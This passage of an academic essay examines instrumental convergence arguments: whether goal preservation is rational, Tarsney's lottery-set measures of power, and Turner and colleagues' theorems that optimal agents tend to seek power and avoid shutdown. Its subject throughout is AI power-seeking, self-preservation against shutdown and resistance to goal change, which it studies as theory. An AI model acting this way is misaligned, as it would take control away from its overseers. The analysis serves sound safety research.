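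Their argument, published in *Philosophical Studies*, depends on a distinction between means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) and ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. If the ends people have reason to pursue depend on what is valuable, his desire gives him no reason to start one. He can still take the necessary steps, and in that sense be means-rational.

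We can set out the argument in five steps.

1. The instrumental convergence thesis appeals only to means-rationality, because its defenders usually assume that an intelligent agent could have any ends at all.
2. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
3. While the agent still has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it by abandoning it.
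4. Once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer has it, so means-rationality no longer requires it to take any means to it.
5. There is therefore no time at which the agent violates means-rationality by abandoning the goal.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* concludes that means-rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, a co-author, wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, and does not predict that agents will do so.

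One reader answered with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. By the argument above, she makes no mistake on the first day, because she is painting, or on the second, because she no longer wants a blue wall.

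The reader replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she wants a blue wall, knows that she won't get one unless she keeps her goal, and chooses not to keep it. Southan and his co-authors call this kind of reply the delay objection and try to answer it. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to a goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

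The dispute is about what "a goal that it has" means in the second step. It could mean a goal the agent has when it omits the means, or one it has when the failure occurs. The familiar principle concerns the time of the omission. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, states it for a single time: if an agent intends an end and believes that some act is a necessary means to it, the agent ought to intend that act. Ferrero adds that it isn't obvious whether rationality also constrains attitudes across different times. But Marian's critic doesn't need such a constraint, because Marian has the goal, the belief about the button and the decision not to press it all at the same time.

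If the time of failure is what matters, the conclusion follows, but the principle becomes hard to believe. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house and knows that this requires a will, but never writes one. The house goes to someone else only after her death, when she no longer has any goals. She has never failed to achieve a goal that she had at the time of failing, yet she has plainly neglected a means to what she wanted. The reason Southan and his co-authors give for their exception applies equally well to her, even though they could say that the exception covers only the loss of a goal and that a will is an ordinary means.

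Part of the timing problem remains. Many philosophers read the principle about means and ends as forbidding a combination of attitudes, so an agent can comply either by taking the means or by giving up the end. If Marian stops wanting a blue wall and only then ignores the button, she never has the forbidden combination. The principle therefore doesn't require anyone to keep their ends. This covers goals that fade or that the agent drops without deliberating. But Southan says that the paper is about intentional change, and an agent that decides to change its goal still has that goal when it decides.

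### Judging the change beforehand

Gallow's agent evaluates changing its desires as it would any other act, by calculating the expected utility using its present desires. If it prefers b, and the change would lead it to take a, the change has lower expected utility than keeping its desires. The later agent's contentment with a matters only if the present agent cares about it. For an agent that maximises expected utility, an act that does worse by its present desires is irrational, so a change that lowers its chance of getting what it wants is never permissible.

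Several readers on LessWrong made this point with paperclips. Suppose two acts each produce ten paperclips, but one also makes the agent want cakes instead. An agent that looks only at the next step has no preference between them. An agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make prefers the act that leaves its goal unchanged, because it would otherwise stop making them. One reader pointed out that planning two steps ahead is usually enough to create this preference. The exception is when the new goal would lead to the same next step. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone loses nothing by dropping the second part if it will never be able to make more paperclips by killing.

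Southan denied that his argument assumes a short-sighted agent. One reader pressed him with the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. The reader took her goal to be minimising the number of times she declines cake, and counted one failure if she abandons it and none if she keeps it. Southan replied that cake wasn't the best case for the argument, but he counted no failures either way, because if she abandons the goal on Monday, it is no longer hers when she declines the slice. He suggested that an agent could look ahead and still regard failing at a goal as irrelevant in a future where it doesn't have that goal.

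Some ordinary desires matter only as long as you have them. If you want curry for dinner but by evening would rather have soup, you lose nothing by missing the curry. But a parent who wants a child to be safe would not take a pill to stop caring, because the parent wants the child to be safe even in futures where the parent no longer cares. Gallow's framework allows both kinds of desire, because a desire function can give any value to a world in which the agent has changed. An agent whose preference for b is like the wish for curry is indifferent between keeping and changing it, while an agent whose preference is like the parent's wish keeps it.

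An agent with only the curry kind of desire might not be neutral about changing its desires, either. Suppose it ranks its options by the expected number of failures, counting a failure only if it still has the goal at the time. If Marian has a 20 per cent chance of botching the wall, keeping her goal carries a 0.2 chance of failure and abandoning it carries none, so she should abandon it. One of the readers similarly argued that an agent that judges every future state by the values it will have then would immediately give itself very easy goals if it could. Southan replied that his argument isn't about maximising satisfaction, and that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything. That reply is fair to the argument as he presents it, but it leaves open how such an agent would choose between keeping a goal and dropping it.

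Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because the Sirens' song will change what he wants. If he sails unbound, he fails to get home only after he has stopped wanting to, so by the paper's timing argument, means-rationality does not require the ropes. Southan could still say that Ulysses should use them because staying on the island would be bad for him. Southan allows that well-being can give people a separate reason to keep their goals, but argues that the convergence thesis can't rely on this reason because it is supposed to apply to agents without well-being too. Most people would think, though, that wanting to get home is already enough reason for Ulysses to use the ropes.

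By the end of the discussion, Southan agreed that "timing problem" was no longer the best name for the argument, which he had changed while revising the paper. The remaining disagreement was about what it is to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Seth Herd, one of the readers, objected that a goal with none of a desire's motivating force is hardly a goal, and that an agent with such a force would be moved to reject the change of goal. Southan said he was writing another paper on this question.

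Most of the detailed replies so far are informal, like these. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the paper in a footnote, together with Gallow and Sharadin, as pushback against instrumental convergence. Its own criticism concerns survival but also bears on desires. An agent may have several final goals, and what helps with one may not help with the set as a whole. For example, an agent that wants both to paint walls and to write poetry might do better overall if it lost its interest in walls. Gallow's model already allows for this, because its desire functions rank complete worlds and so take all of the agent's goals into account.

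Whether a real system would judge a change to its desires by its present desires depends on how people build it. One reader argued that people will probably build AI systems that do this, because humans roughly do it themselves and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that the argument no longer rests on instrumental rationality alone and would not cover a superintelligence radically unlike anything we know.

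## Comparing positions by what an agent can bring about from them

Take or Wait, the counter game and the choice about desires each needed its own calculation. Tarsney looks for a general way to rank the positions an agent could move to, so that an agent with unknown desires is likely to choose the higher-ranked one. He leaves changes of desire out of his model by assuming that the agent is certain it will always want what it wants now. He proposes that a position gives an agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of results from it.

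### Lottery sets

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Each strategy an agent can follow from a position produces a lottery, and the set of all these lotteries is the position's lottery set.

If there are only three outcomes, we can draw lottery sets inside a triangle. Each corner represents getting one outcome for certain, the centre represents equal chances of all three, and a point near a corner represents a lottery that makes that corner's outcome likely. If the agent has no choices left, its lottery set is a single point. If it can choose between two certain outcomes, its lottery set is the whole edge joining them, because it can also choose randomly between them with any probabilities. In the stamp tree, an agent that sets out to earn money has a 0.2 chance of getting nothing whatever it does, and it can divide the other 0.8 between the rare stamp and the coin. Its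 lottery set is a line segment parallel to the edge joining stamp and coin, a fifth of the way from that edge to the corner for nothing.

Because the agent can randomise, its lottery set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Expected utility changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so at least one corner of the set is as good as any other point in it. The agent therefore gains nothing by randomising, but allowing it to do so gives lottery sets the simple shape that Tarsney's proofs rely on.

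### Random agents and grades of convergence

Tarsney draws the agent's desire function at random, with values between 0 and 1, and sets three conditions on the draw:

- It is symmetric: exchanging the values of two outcomes never changes how probable a desire function is.
- It is regular: every region with positive volume in the space of desire functions has positive probability, so no broad kind of desire is impossible.
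- It is almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent likes all the outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

Gallow's normally sampled desires meet these conditions, except that their values are not limited to between 0 and 1, which makes no difference to any choice. Tarsney requires neither independence nor Gallow's assumption that values are symmetric about their average. Without symmetry, even an agent making a single choice between two acts may be more likely to choose one than the other. Suppose one act leads to the first of three outcomes for certain, and the other gives an even chance of the second or the third. If the agent wants just one outcome and is indifferent between the rest, it takes the gamble two times in three. If it dislikes just one outcome, it takes the certain outcome two times in three.

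Tarsney then distinguishes three grades of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent, offered two positions that the ranking orders, is at least as likely to choose the higher as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, even if the probability is only 50.1 per cent, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each claim must hold under every distribution that meets the three conditions, and the agent is assumed to toss a fair coin when two positions are equally good.

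### When one lottery set contains another

Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another.

| Relation | What it requires | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery of the weaker position is inside the stronger position's lottery set, and none is on its boundary | Absolute |
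| Relabelled inclusion | Inclusion holds once we exchange the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
| Relabelled interiority | Interiority holds once we exchange the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion is the simplest comparison. An agent in the stronger position can do anything it could have done in the weaker one, so it can't do worse. To show that the agent is more likely than not to choose the stronger position, Tarsney takes a lottery that only that position offers. Given the shape of lottery sets, some desire function ranks this lottery above everything the weaker position offers. Small changes to that function don't reverse the preference, and by regularity the agent's desires have a positive probability of falling within that range. If they do, the agent chooses the stronger position. Otherwise, it either still chooses the stronger position or chooses between the two with equal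 probability.

For example, suppose one position offers a choice of two prizes and another offers those two plus a third prize. If no two prizes tie, the third is the favourite one time in three, and the agent then chooses the position with three prizes. The rest of the time it is indifferent and tosses a coin, so it chooses that position with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

The online post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* describes someone who can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. They can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open. If this detour has no disadvantage, a random agent chooses trade school with probability 2/3. Half of that probability comes from agents who want a college career and toss a coin between two equally good routes. If the detour is even slightly worse,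 everyone who wants a college career goes straight to college, and the probability falls to 1/3, although trade school still leaves more careers open.

Interiority avoids this problem because the stronger position extends the lottery set in every direction. It therefore offers every lottery close to the weaker position's best one, including one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Unless the agent likes all outcomes equally, that lottery is better, so the agent chooses the stronger position with probability 1.

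We can put any agent's values for three outcomes on a scale where the best is worth 1, the worst is worth 0 and the middle one is worth m, without changing its choices. Suppose a small budget lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others, while a large budget lets it give any one outcome a probability of 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. The small budget is worth 0.5 + 0.25m to the agent and the large one is worth 0.8 + 0.1m. The large budget is therefore worth 0.3 − 0.15m more, which is at least 0.15 whatever the agent wants.

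Interiority is demanding, though, because it requires every lottery in the weaker position to give every outcome a positive probability. A lottery that rules out an outcome is on the edge of the triangle, so an agent that can already prevent one outcome for certain can't move to a position that is stronger in this sense.

### Relabelling the outcomes

An agent choosing between a stamp and a coin seems to have as much power as one choosing between a medal and a map, although neither lottery set contains the other. Tarsney allows for this by swapping the labels of outcomes before comparing the sets. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a lottery set to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it less attractive, so relabelled inclusion is weakly convergent.

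In Take or Wait, for example, the later prizes include a relabelled copy of the first prize. Relabelled inclusion guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to wait as to take the first prize. This is much weaker than the result for ten prizes without ties, where the probability of waiting is 0.9.

Sometimes the additional options make no difference. In a tree that Tarsney constructs, the agent can go up to a fixed lottery or go down and choose between two others:

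| Path | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower lottery, so going down offers a relabelled copy of what going up offers, plus a second lottery. But the third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it has the opposite preference. The second lower lottery helps only agents that would have gone down without it, so the probability of going down is still one half.

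Relabelled interiority rules out such cases. The weaker position and its relabelled copy are each equally likely to be better than the other. Suppose their sets differ (if they don't, the stronger position contains the weaker one, and ordinary inclusion applies). Then some desires favour the weaker position and others favour the copy, and if we gradually change the first kind into the second, we pass through desires that make the two exactly equal. Under those desires, the stronger position is better than both, because the copy lies in its interior. Some nearby desires therefore slightly favour the weaker position over the copy but still favour the stronger position over the weaker one. By regularity, these desires have positive probability, so the stronger position is more likely to be better than the weaker one than to be worse.

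An example with three outcomes shows how large the effect might be. Position X is a fixed lottery that gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. In position Y, the outcomes have base probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the agent can divide the remaining 0.3 among them as it likes. Dividing it evenly produces 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a relabelled copy of X, and the agent can also shift probability from there towards any outcome. An agent that wants only outcome 1 still chooses X, where that outcome has a probability of 0.6 rather than at most 0.4. If the agent's values for the three outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed, it chooses Y with a probability of about 0.62.

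To show that an agent can choose the weaker position, Tarsney uses a case that doesn't meet his own definition. The case compares a choice between outcomes 1 and 2 with an even chance of outcomes 3 and 4. With four outcomes, the triangle becomes a solid with four corners, and the choice between outcomes 1 and 2 is a line, which has no interior. Counting points between the ends of the line as interior would make the theorem false. For example, if we widen the lower branch of his tree so that its first option is 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, the relabelled upper lottery lies between the ends, yet the agent still takes the lower branch only half the time. The theorem is correct if the stronger lottery set extends in every direction, as Y's does.

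Relabelling also ignores how similar the outcomes are. Alexander Turner and colleagues used relabelling in an earlier theorem about shutdown, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests it with an example he calls Dreamland. An agent can enter one of two rooms, each with a few states to move between, or Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep in various ways. Once in Dreamland, it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains relabelled copies of everything the rooms offer, so the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. Thorstad argues that if they really would, designers could easily avoid the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If instead the agents would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, counting states predicts little, which also undermines the argument that agents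 avoid shutdown because it is only one state. The ribbon-wrapped prizes in Take or Wait raise the same difficulty, and it applies equally to Tarsney's symmetric distributions.

### When outcomes record the act

Three of the four relations can hold only if different acts can lead to the same outcome, which never happens in a grand-world decision. Neither act's lottery set can therefore contain the other's. Relabelled interiority is also impossible, because the stronger position would have to give some probability to every outcome, including those that only the other act can bring about. That leaves relabelled inclusion, which guarantees only weak convergence.

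Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions, so he could accept Tarsney's proofs and still doubt that we can learn much about such agents from them. Tarsney concedes that no goal is absolutely convergent if an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to a particular kind of act. But the proofs remain a good guide to an agent that cares mainly about results and only slightly about how it gets them. The large budget above is better by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a slight distaste for acquiring budgets wouldn't change the agent's choice.

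### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that several of the usual convergent means increase an agent's power in these senses. A dead agent can do nothing more, so its lottery set is a single point. If the agent could produce the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, the lottery set for survival includes the one for death, and survival is strictly convergent. Survival is usually also absolutely convergent, unless the lottery that follows death is on the boundary of what the living agent can achieve.

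The argument idealises by assuming that an idle living agent leaves the world in the same condition as a dead one. This is false if other people respond to the agent's continued existence, or if the agent cares whether it is alive. The argument also assumes that survival gives the agent something to do, but in Gallow's roulette game the safe option gives it nothing to do.

Tarsney's treatment of information relies on an idea similar to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Hosiasson gave a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

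By Good's theorem, an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Suppose a farmer can plant wheat or rice, and a wet year is as likely as a dry one.

| Crop | Dry year | Wet year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Rice | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Without a forecast, the farmer plants wheat and expects 6. With a perfect forecast, the farmer plants wheat in dry years and rice in wet ones, and expects (10 + 8)/2 = 9. The forecast raises the farmer's expected value from the higher of the two crops' averages to the average of the best values in each kind of year.

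In general, let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of an observation, and let EU(A | Eₖ) be the expected utility of act A after the agent has seen Eₖ. The theorem says that

max over A of Σ P(Eₖ) · EU(A | Eₖ) ≤ Σ P(Eₖ) · max over A of EU(A | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of choosing now, when the agent must pick one act for all the results, and the right side is the value of choosing after it sees the result, when it can pick a different act for each. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best for every result. An agent that receives free information could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so in Tarsney's terms its lottery set never shrinks. He counts cognitive enhancement as a way of gaining information, because a better mind can extract more from the evidence it already has.

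This holds only if getting the information has no drawback that matters to the agent. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of choosing between a crime novel and a biography. You could read a plot summary for free, but it would spoil the novel, so you would rather choose without it. In another of his cases, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that you would look out of the window to check for rain, and $2 in a white box if she foresaw that you would not. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do look, you become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your present estimate. A causalist therefore prefers not to look, although looking is free and the weather is irrelevant. Pay for Ignorance is a similar case for evidentialists.

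Tarsney's trees exclude such predictors because the probabilities at chance points are fixed in advance. He also assumes precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing rules for how such agents should choose. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, conclude that "look before you leap" is good advice only when looking is a way of making your act depend on the answer to a question.

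Tarsney acknowledges that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power fit least well. If they make an agent better at bringing about every outcome, as the large budget does, acquiring them is absolutely convergent. But few real resources help with everything, and acquiring resources usually takes time that the agent could use for something else.

The relations apply to technology, such as the one-day upgrade to steps of 3 in the counter game. With the upgrade, the agent can end at any of three positions, and without it at any of four. Neither set contains the other, but the four include a relabelled copy of the three, so by relabelled inclusion the agent has more power without the upgrade. If upgraded steps can be 1 or 3, the upgraded agent can reach seven positions and has more power than it would without the upgrade. These rankings match the probabilities that upgrading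 is best when the positions have independent values, which are 3/7 in the first case and 7/11 in the second. But the ranking is a poor guide to an agent that wants to push the counter as far as possible, because that agent upgrades in both cases.

### Taking a risk to gain power

These results also bear on what an agent will give up to reach a stronger position. Tarsney considers an agent that can stay in a weaker position or take a gamble. With probability p the gamble leads to a bad outcome, and otherwise it leads to a stronger position. Write V for the agent's expected utility from each. The agent gambles if (1 − p) · V(strong) + p · V(bad) exceeds V(weak), which means that

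p < (V(strong) − V(weak)) / (V(strong) − V(bad)).

If the stronger position is better by interiority, the right side is positive for every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, so each of them will accept some risk. In the budget example, suppose the bad outcome is the worst of the three. An agent that wants only one outcome (m = 0) will accept a risk of up to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, to get the large budget. An agent that is equally happy with two of the outcomes (m = 1) will accept up to 0.15/0.9, or about 17 per cent.

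Inclusion alone gives no such guarantee. An agent that can already choose its favourite prize won't risk anything to add another to the list.

### Why no ranking covers every case

The four relations leave most pairs of positions unranked, because nearly every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that, under his conditions, no numerical measure of power both ranks all positions and predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

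His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can remove one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

| The agent's values | Remove one outcome | Raise one to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Content with two outcomes (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Wants only one outcome (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

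Agents of the first kind all prefer to remove an outcome, and agents of the second kind all prefer to raise one. Regularity excludes distributions with only one kind of agent, but it allows others as close to them as we like. So almost every agent chooses the first position under some admissible distributions, and almost every agent chooses the second under others. Whichever position a ranking puts higher, it makes the wrong prediction for some admissible distribution. The proof extends to any larger number of outcomes.

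One measure Tarsney considers is the agent's average ability to bring about an event, where an event is any set of outcomes. With three outcomes there are eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one. The highest probability the agent can give an event, averaged over all eight, is 0.69 if it can remove an outcome and 0.65 if it can raise one. The position that allows removing an outcome therefore ranks higher on this measure, although an agent that wants only one outcome would choose the position that allows raising one.

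The theorem still allows someone who knows more about the agent's desires to predict what it will do. On the scale with values 1, m and 0, removing an outcome is worth 0.5 + 0.5m and raising one is worth 0.6 + 0.2m, so the agent removes an outcome if m is above 1/3. This happens with probability 2/3 if the values are independent and uniformly distributed, and about 0.68 if they are normal.

Restoring the mirror-image assumption would settle this pair. For every agent with middle value m, there would be an equally likely one with middle value 1 − m. At least one of the two values is above 1/3, so a random agent would be at least as likely to remove an outcome as to raise one. But other pairs would remain unsettled. For example, one position might let the agent either remove an outcome or raise one, while another lets it assign probabilities of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02 to the outcomes in any order.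 Agents with m near 0 or 1 prefer the first position, and those with m near one half prefer the second, so the prediction still depends on how common each kind of agent is.

### Absolute power

An agent has absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Its lottery set is the whole triangle. No position can be better for any agent, and nearly all positions are worse for most agents, so the gaps in the ranking matter less for absolute power. Inclusion ranks it above every position that lacks it, while interiority ranks it above those where the agent can't guarantee or exclude any outcome.

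The probability that an agent chooses a position changes continuously with the set of lotteries available from it, so nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Suppose there are three outcomes, with their values rescaled so that the best is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. An agent that can give any outcome a probability of 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the others, has a position worth 0.98 + 0.01m. Being able to remove one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two, is worth 0.5 + 0.5m. The agent therefore prefers near-absolute power unless m is above about 0.98. If the original values are independent and uniformly distributed, about 98 per cent of agents would choose near-absolute power.

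An agent that would choose absolute power if offered it may not take risks to get it. Suppose an agent that can already remove one of three outcomes gets a chance at absolute power, and failure would lead to its worst outcome. It will accept a risk of failure of up to (1 − m)/2, where m is the value it gives the middle outcome on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). This limit is 50 per cent if it wants only one outcome and zero if it is content with two. Tarsney therefore says that absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what future AI agents will do if they live among many others of comparable strength, as even the most powerful people do now. Near-absolute power would be out of their reach, and seeking power would bring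 risks and close off options such as a quiet private life.

Absolute power is also an idealisation, and Tarsney says it may be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For example, an agent that has seized power can't bring about a history in which nobody ever seized it, and some agents might want such a history most of all.

### Whether the value of power is trivial

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is valuable. His objection applies most directly to defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, which he says is valuable only in the way that a free birthday candle is.

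Tarsney replies that Gallow is criticising a definition relative to the agent's own ends, whereas an observer can work out a lottery set without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney admits that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary. He thinks they are still worthwhile because they imply that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power, and because they give a single explanation that covers survival, information and perhaps resources.

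The reply succeeds against the charge of tautology, and the results about risk are relevant to pursuit as well as value. But the birthday candle remains a problem for inclusion. An agent with a free candle can do everything it could do without one, and can also light it, so having the candle is strictly convergent too. Interiority excludes the candle because a candle doesn't help with every outcome, but it also excludes most of the resources that people worry about for the same reason.

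Thorstad has a related objection to defining power as an agent's ability to achieve its goals. An agent that seeks power in this sense might be putting itself in the best position to save the whales or drink green tea. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would defer to anyone who asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He suggests that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

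## Long-run decisions in Markov models and resource models

Tarsney's decision trees all end. In the models researchers use for reinforcement learning, a way of training software by rewarding it, the agent can keep choosing forever and can return to places it has already been. The best-known theorems about power-seeking use models of this kind, and several of these theorems are about shutdown.

### States, rewards and patience

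A Markov decision process consists of states, acts and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for each current state and act. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives every time it is in that state. A policy specifies an act for each state.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as about 7.3. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Discounting at a constant rate is Strotz's harmony case, so the agent never wants to revise its plan. With γ near 0, the agent cares only about the next state. As γ approaches 1, it ranks policies by their average reward per step in the long run, and a state it passes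 through only once no longer matters.

These models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, one that every act leads back to. The agent still collects that state's reward at every step, so an agent with unusual desires can prefer being shut down to anything else.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the power of a state by how much an optimal agent could achieve from there on, averaged over many reward functions:

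POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the reward of the state it is in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

### A graph with one dead end

Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a hallway. From the hallway it must enter one of three rooms, where it stays for ever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the hallway has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

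If the agent cares only about its long-run average, it shuts down when it likes the shutdown state better than all three rooms, so it carries on with probability 3/4. As in Take or Wait, this holds for any distribution that is symmetric across the four states and gives ties probability zero.

A less patient agent also cares about the hallway. It carries on if

(1 − γ) · R(hallway) + γ · max(R(room 1), R(room 2), R(room 3)) > R(off).

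With uniform rewards, the probability of this is the average value of the left side, 1/2 + γ/4. If the agent has to walk through ten hallways in a row, with independent rewards, the probability is 1/2 + γ¹⁰/4.

| Discount factor | One hallway | Ten hallways |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.587 |
| 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.726 |
| Long-run average | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Each entry is the probability of carrying on. Whether an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 counts as patient depends on how far away the options are. If it gives little weight to what happens after ten steps, it gains little from having three rooms available at that point.

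### A majority of relabellings

Turner and colleagues wanted results that don't depend on one probability distribution, so they gave "most reward functions" a special meaning. They define a reward function's orbit as all the functions produced by reassigning its numbers to the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions fit the claim as fit its opposite, ignoring those that fit neither.

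For example, suppose a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the others. The hallway graph has six states, so there are six such functions. A fully patient agent carries on if the rewarded state is one of the three rooms, and shuts down if it is the shutdown state. The agent is indifferent if the rewarded state is the start or the hallway, because it can't stay in either. Three of the six functions therefore favour carrying on, and one favours shutting down.

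One of their theorems holds at every discount factor. It compares two acts by the visits each makes possible, where a record of visits gives the discounted time the agent spends in each state. Most reward functions favour the first act if two conditions hold:

- The records it makes possible include a relabelled copy of those the second act makes possible, and the relabelling only swaps pairs of states or leaves them alone.
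- The agent can reach the states that follow only by doing one of these two acts, or an equivalent one, at the fork.

The first condition is hard to meet. The hallway graph doesn't meet it, because an agent that shuts down spends every later step in one state, while an agent that carries on has to spend a step in the hallway. Swapping state labels therefore can't turn the first agent's record of visited states into one the second agent could produce.

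Their other main theorem needs weaker assumptions about the graph but applies only to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It compares the patterns an agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle, and leaves out states the agent only passes through. Suppose one set of patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and the agent's remaining patterns share no states with either set, not counting patterns that are never uniquely best. Then most reward functions favour ending up in the first set over the second. It follows that, for any given state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, provided the agent could also stay in another state.

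That result covers where the agent ends up, not which states it passes through. A robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room will tend not to, but it may still cross the centre. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave that state, so an agent that doesn't want to end up there must never enter it.

Whether most reward functions favour an option over shutdown can depend on how patient the agent is. Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a graph where the agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room. Each room has an entry state and two others, and in the left room the agent can stay in only one of these. Suppose the agent discounts the future and likes every state equally except one, which it likes less. The left room is worse than shutdown if the disliked state is the room's entry or the one place where the agent can stay, and better only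 if it is the shutdown state. Two of these reward functions therefore favour shutdown and one favours the left room, which contradicts Thorstad's statement that most reward functions favour the left room at any discount factor. For a fully patient agent the entry stops mattering, so one reward function favours each option, which just satisfies the definition of "most".

Turner and colleagues show that power changes continuously with γ, so an act that leads to strictly more power for a fully patient agent also leads to strictly more power for a sufficiently patient one. They leave the corresponding result for the probability of choosing the act to future work.

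An act that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal. In one of their graphs, one act leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet with independent uniform rewards the first act is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. As in the trade-school example, the more powerful state is a detour for agents that don't want the extra option it offers.

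### Agents that choose badly

Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging over the best policies the agent knows about, instead of the best that exist. Otherwise, oddly, you would count as having the power to win the lottery, because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. Their example is a graph with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one exact act among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has power 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy states, and to 5/6 if it knows the whole graph. The agent gains this power without moving, much as Bostrom's account of cognitive enhancement would suggest.

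Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. They treat a decision rule as a function of some parameter, such as a utility function, and ask how swapping the parameter's entries changes the decision. In their simplified version of the game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, an optimal player dies. If death's utility is swapped with either fruit's, the player survives, so each assignment of utilities that makes death optimal corresponds to two that don't.

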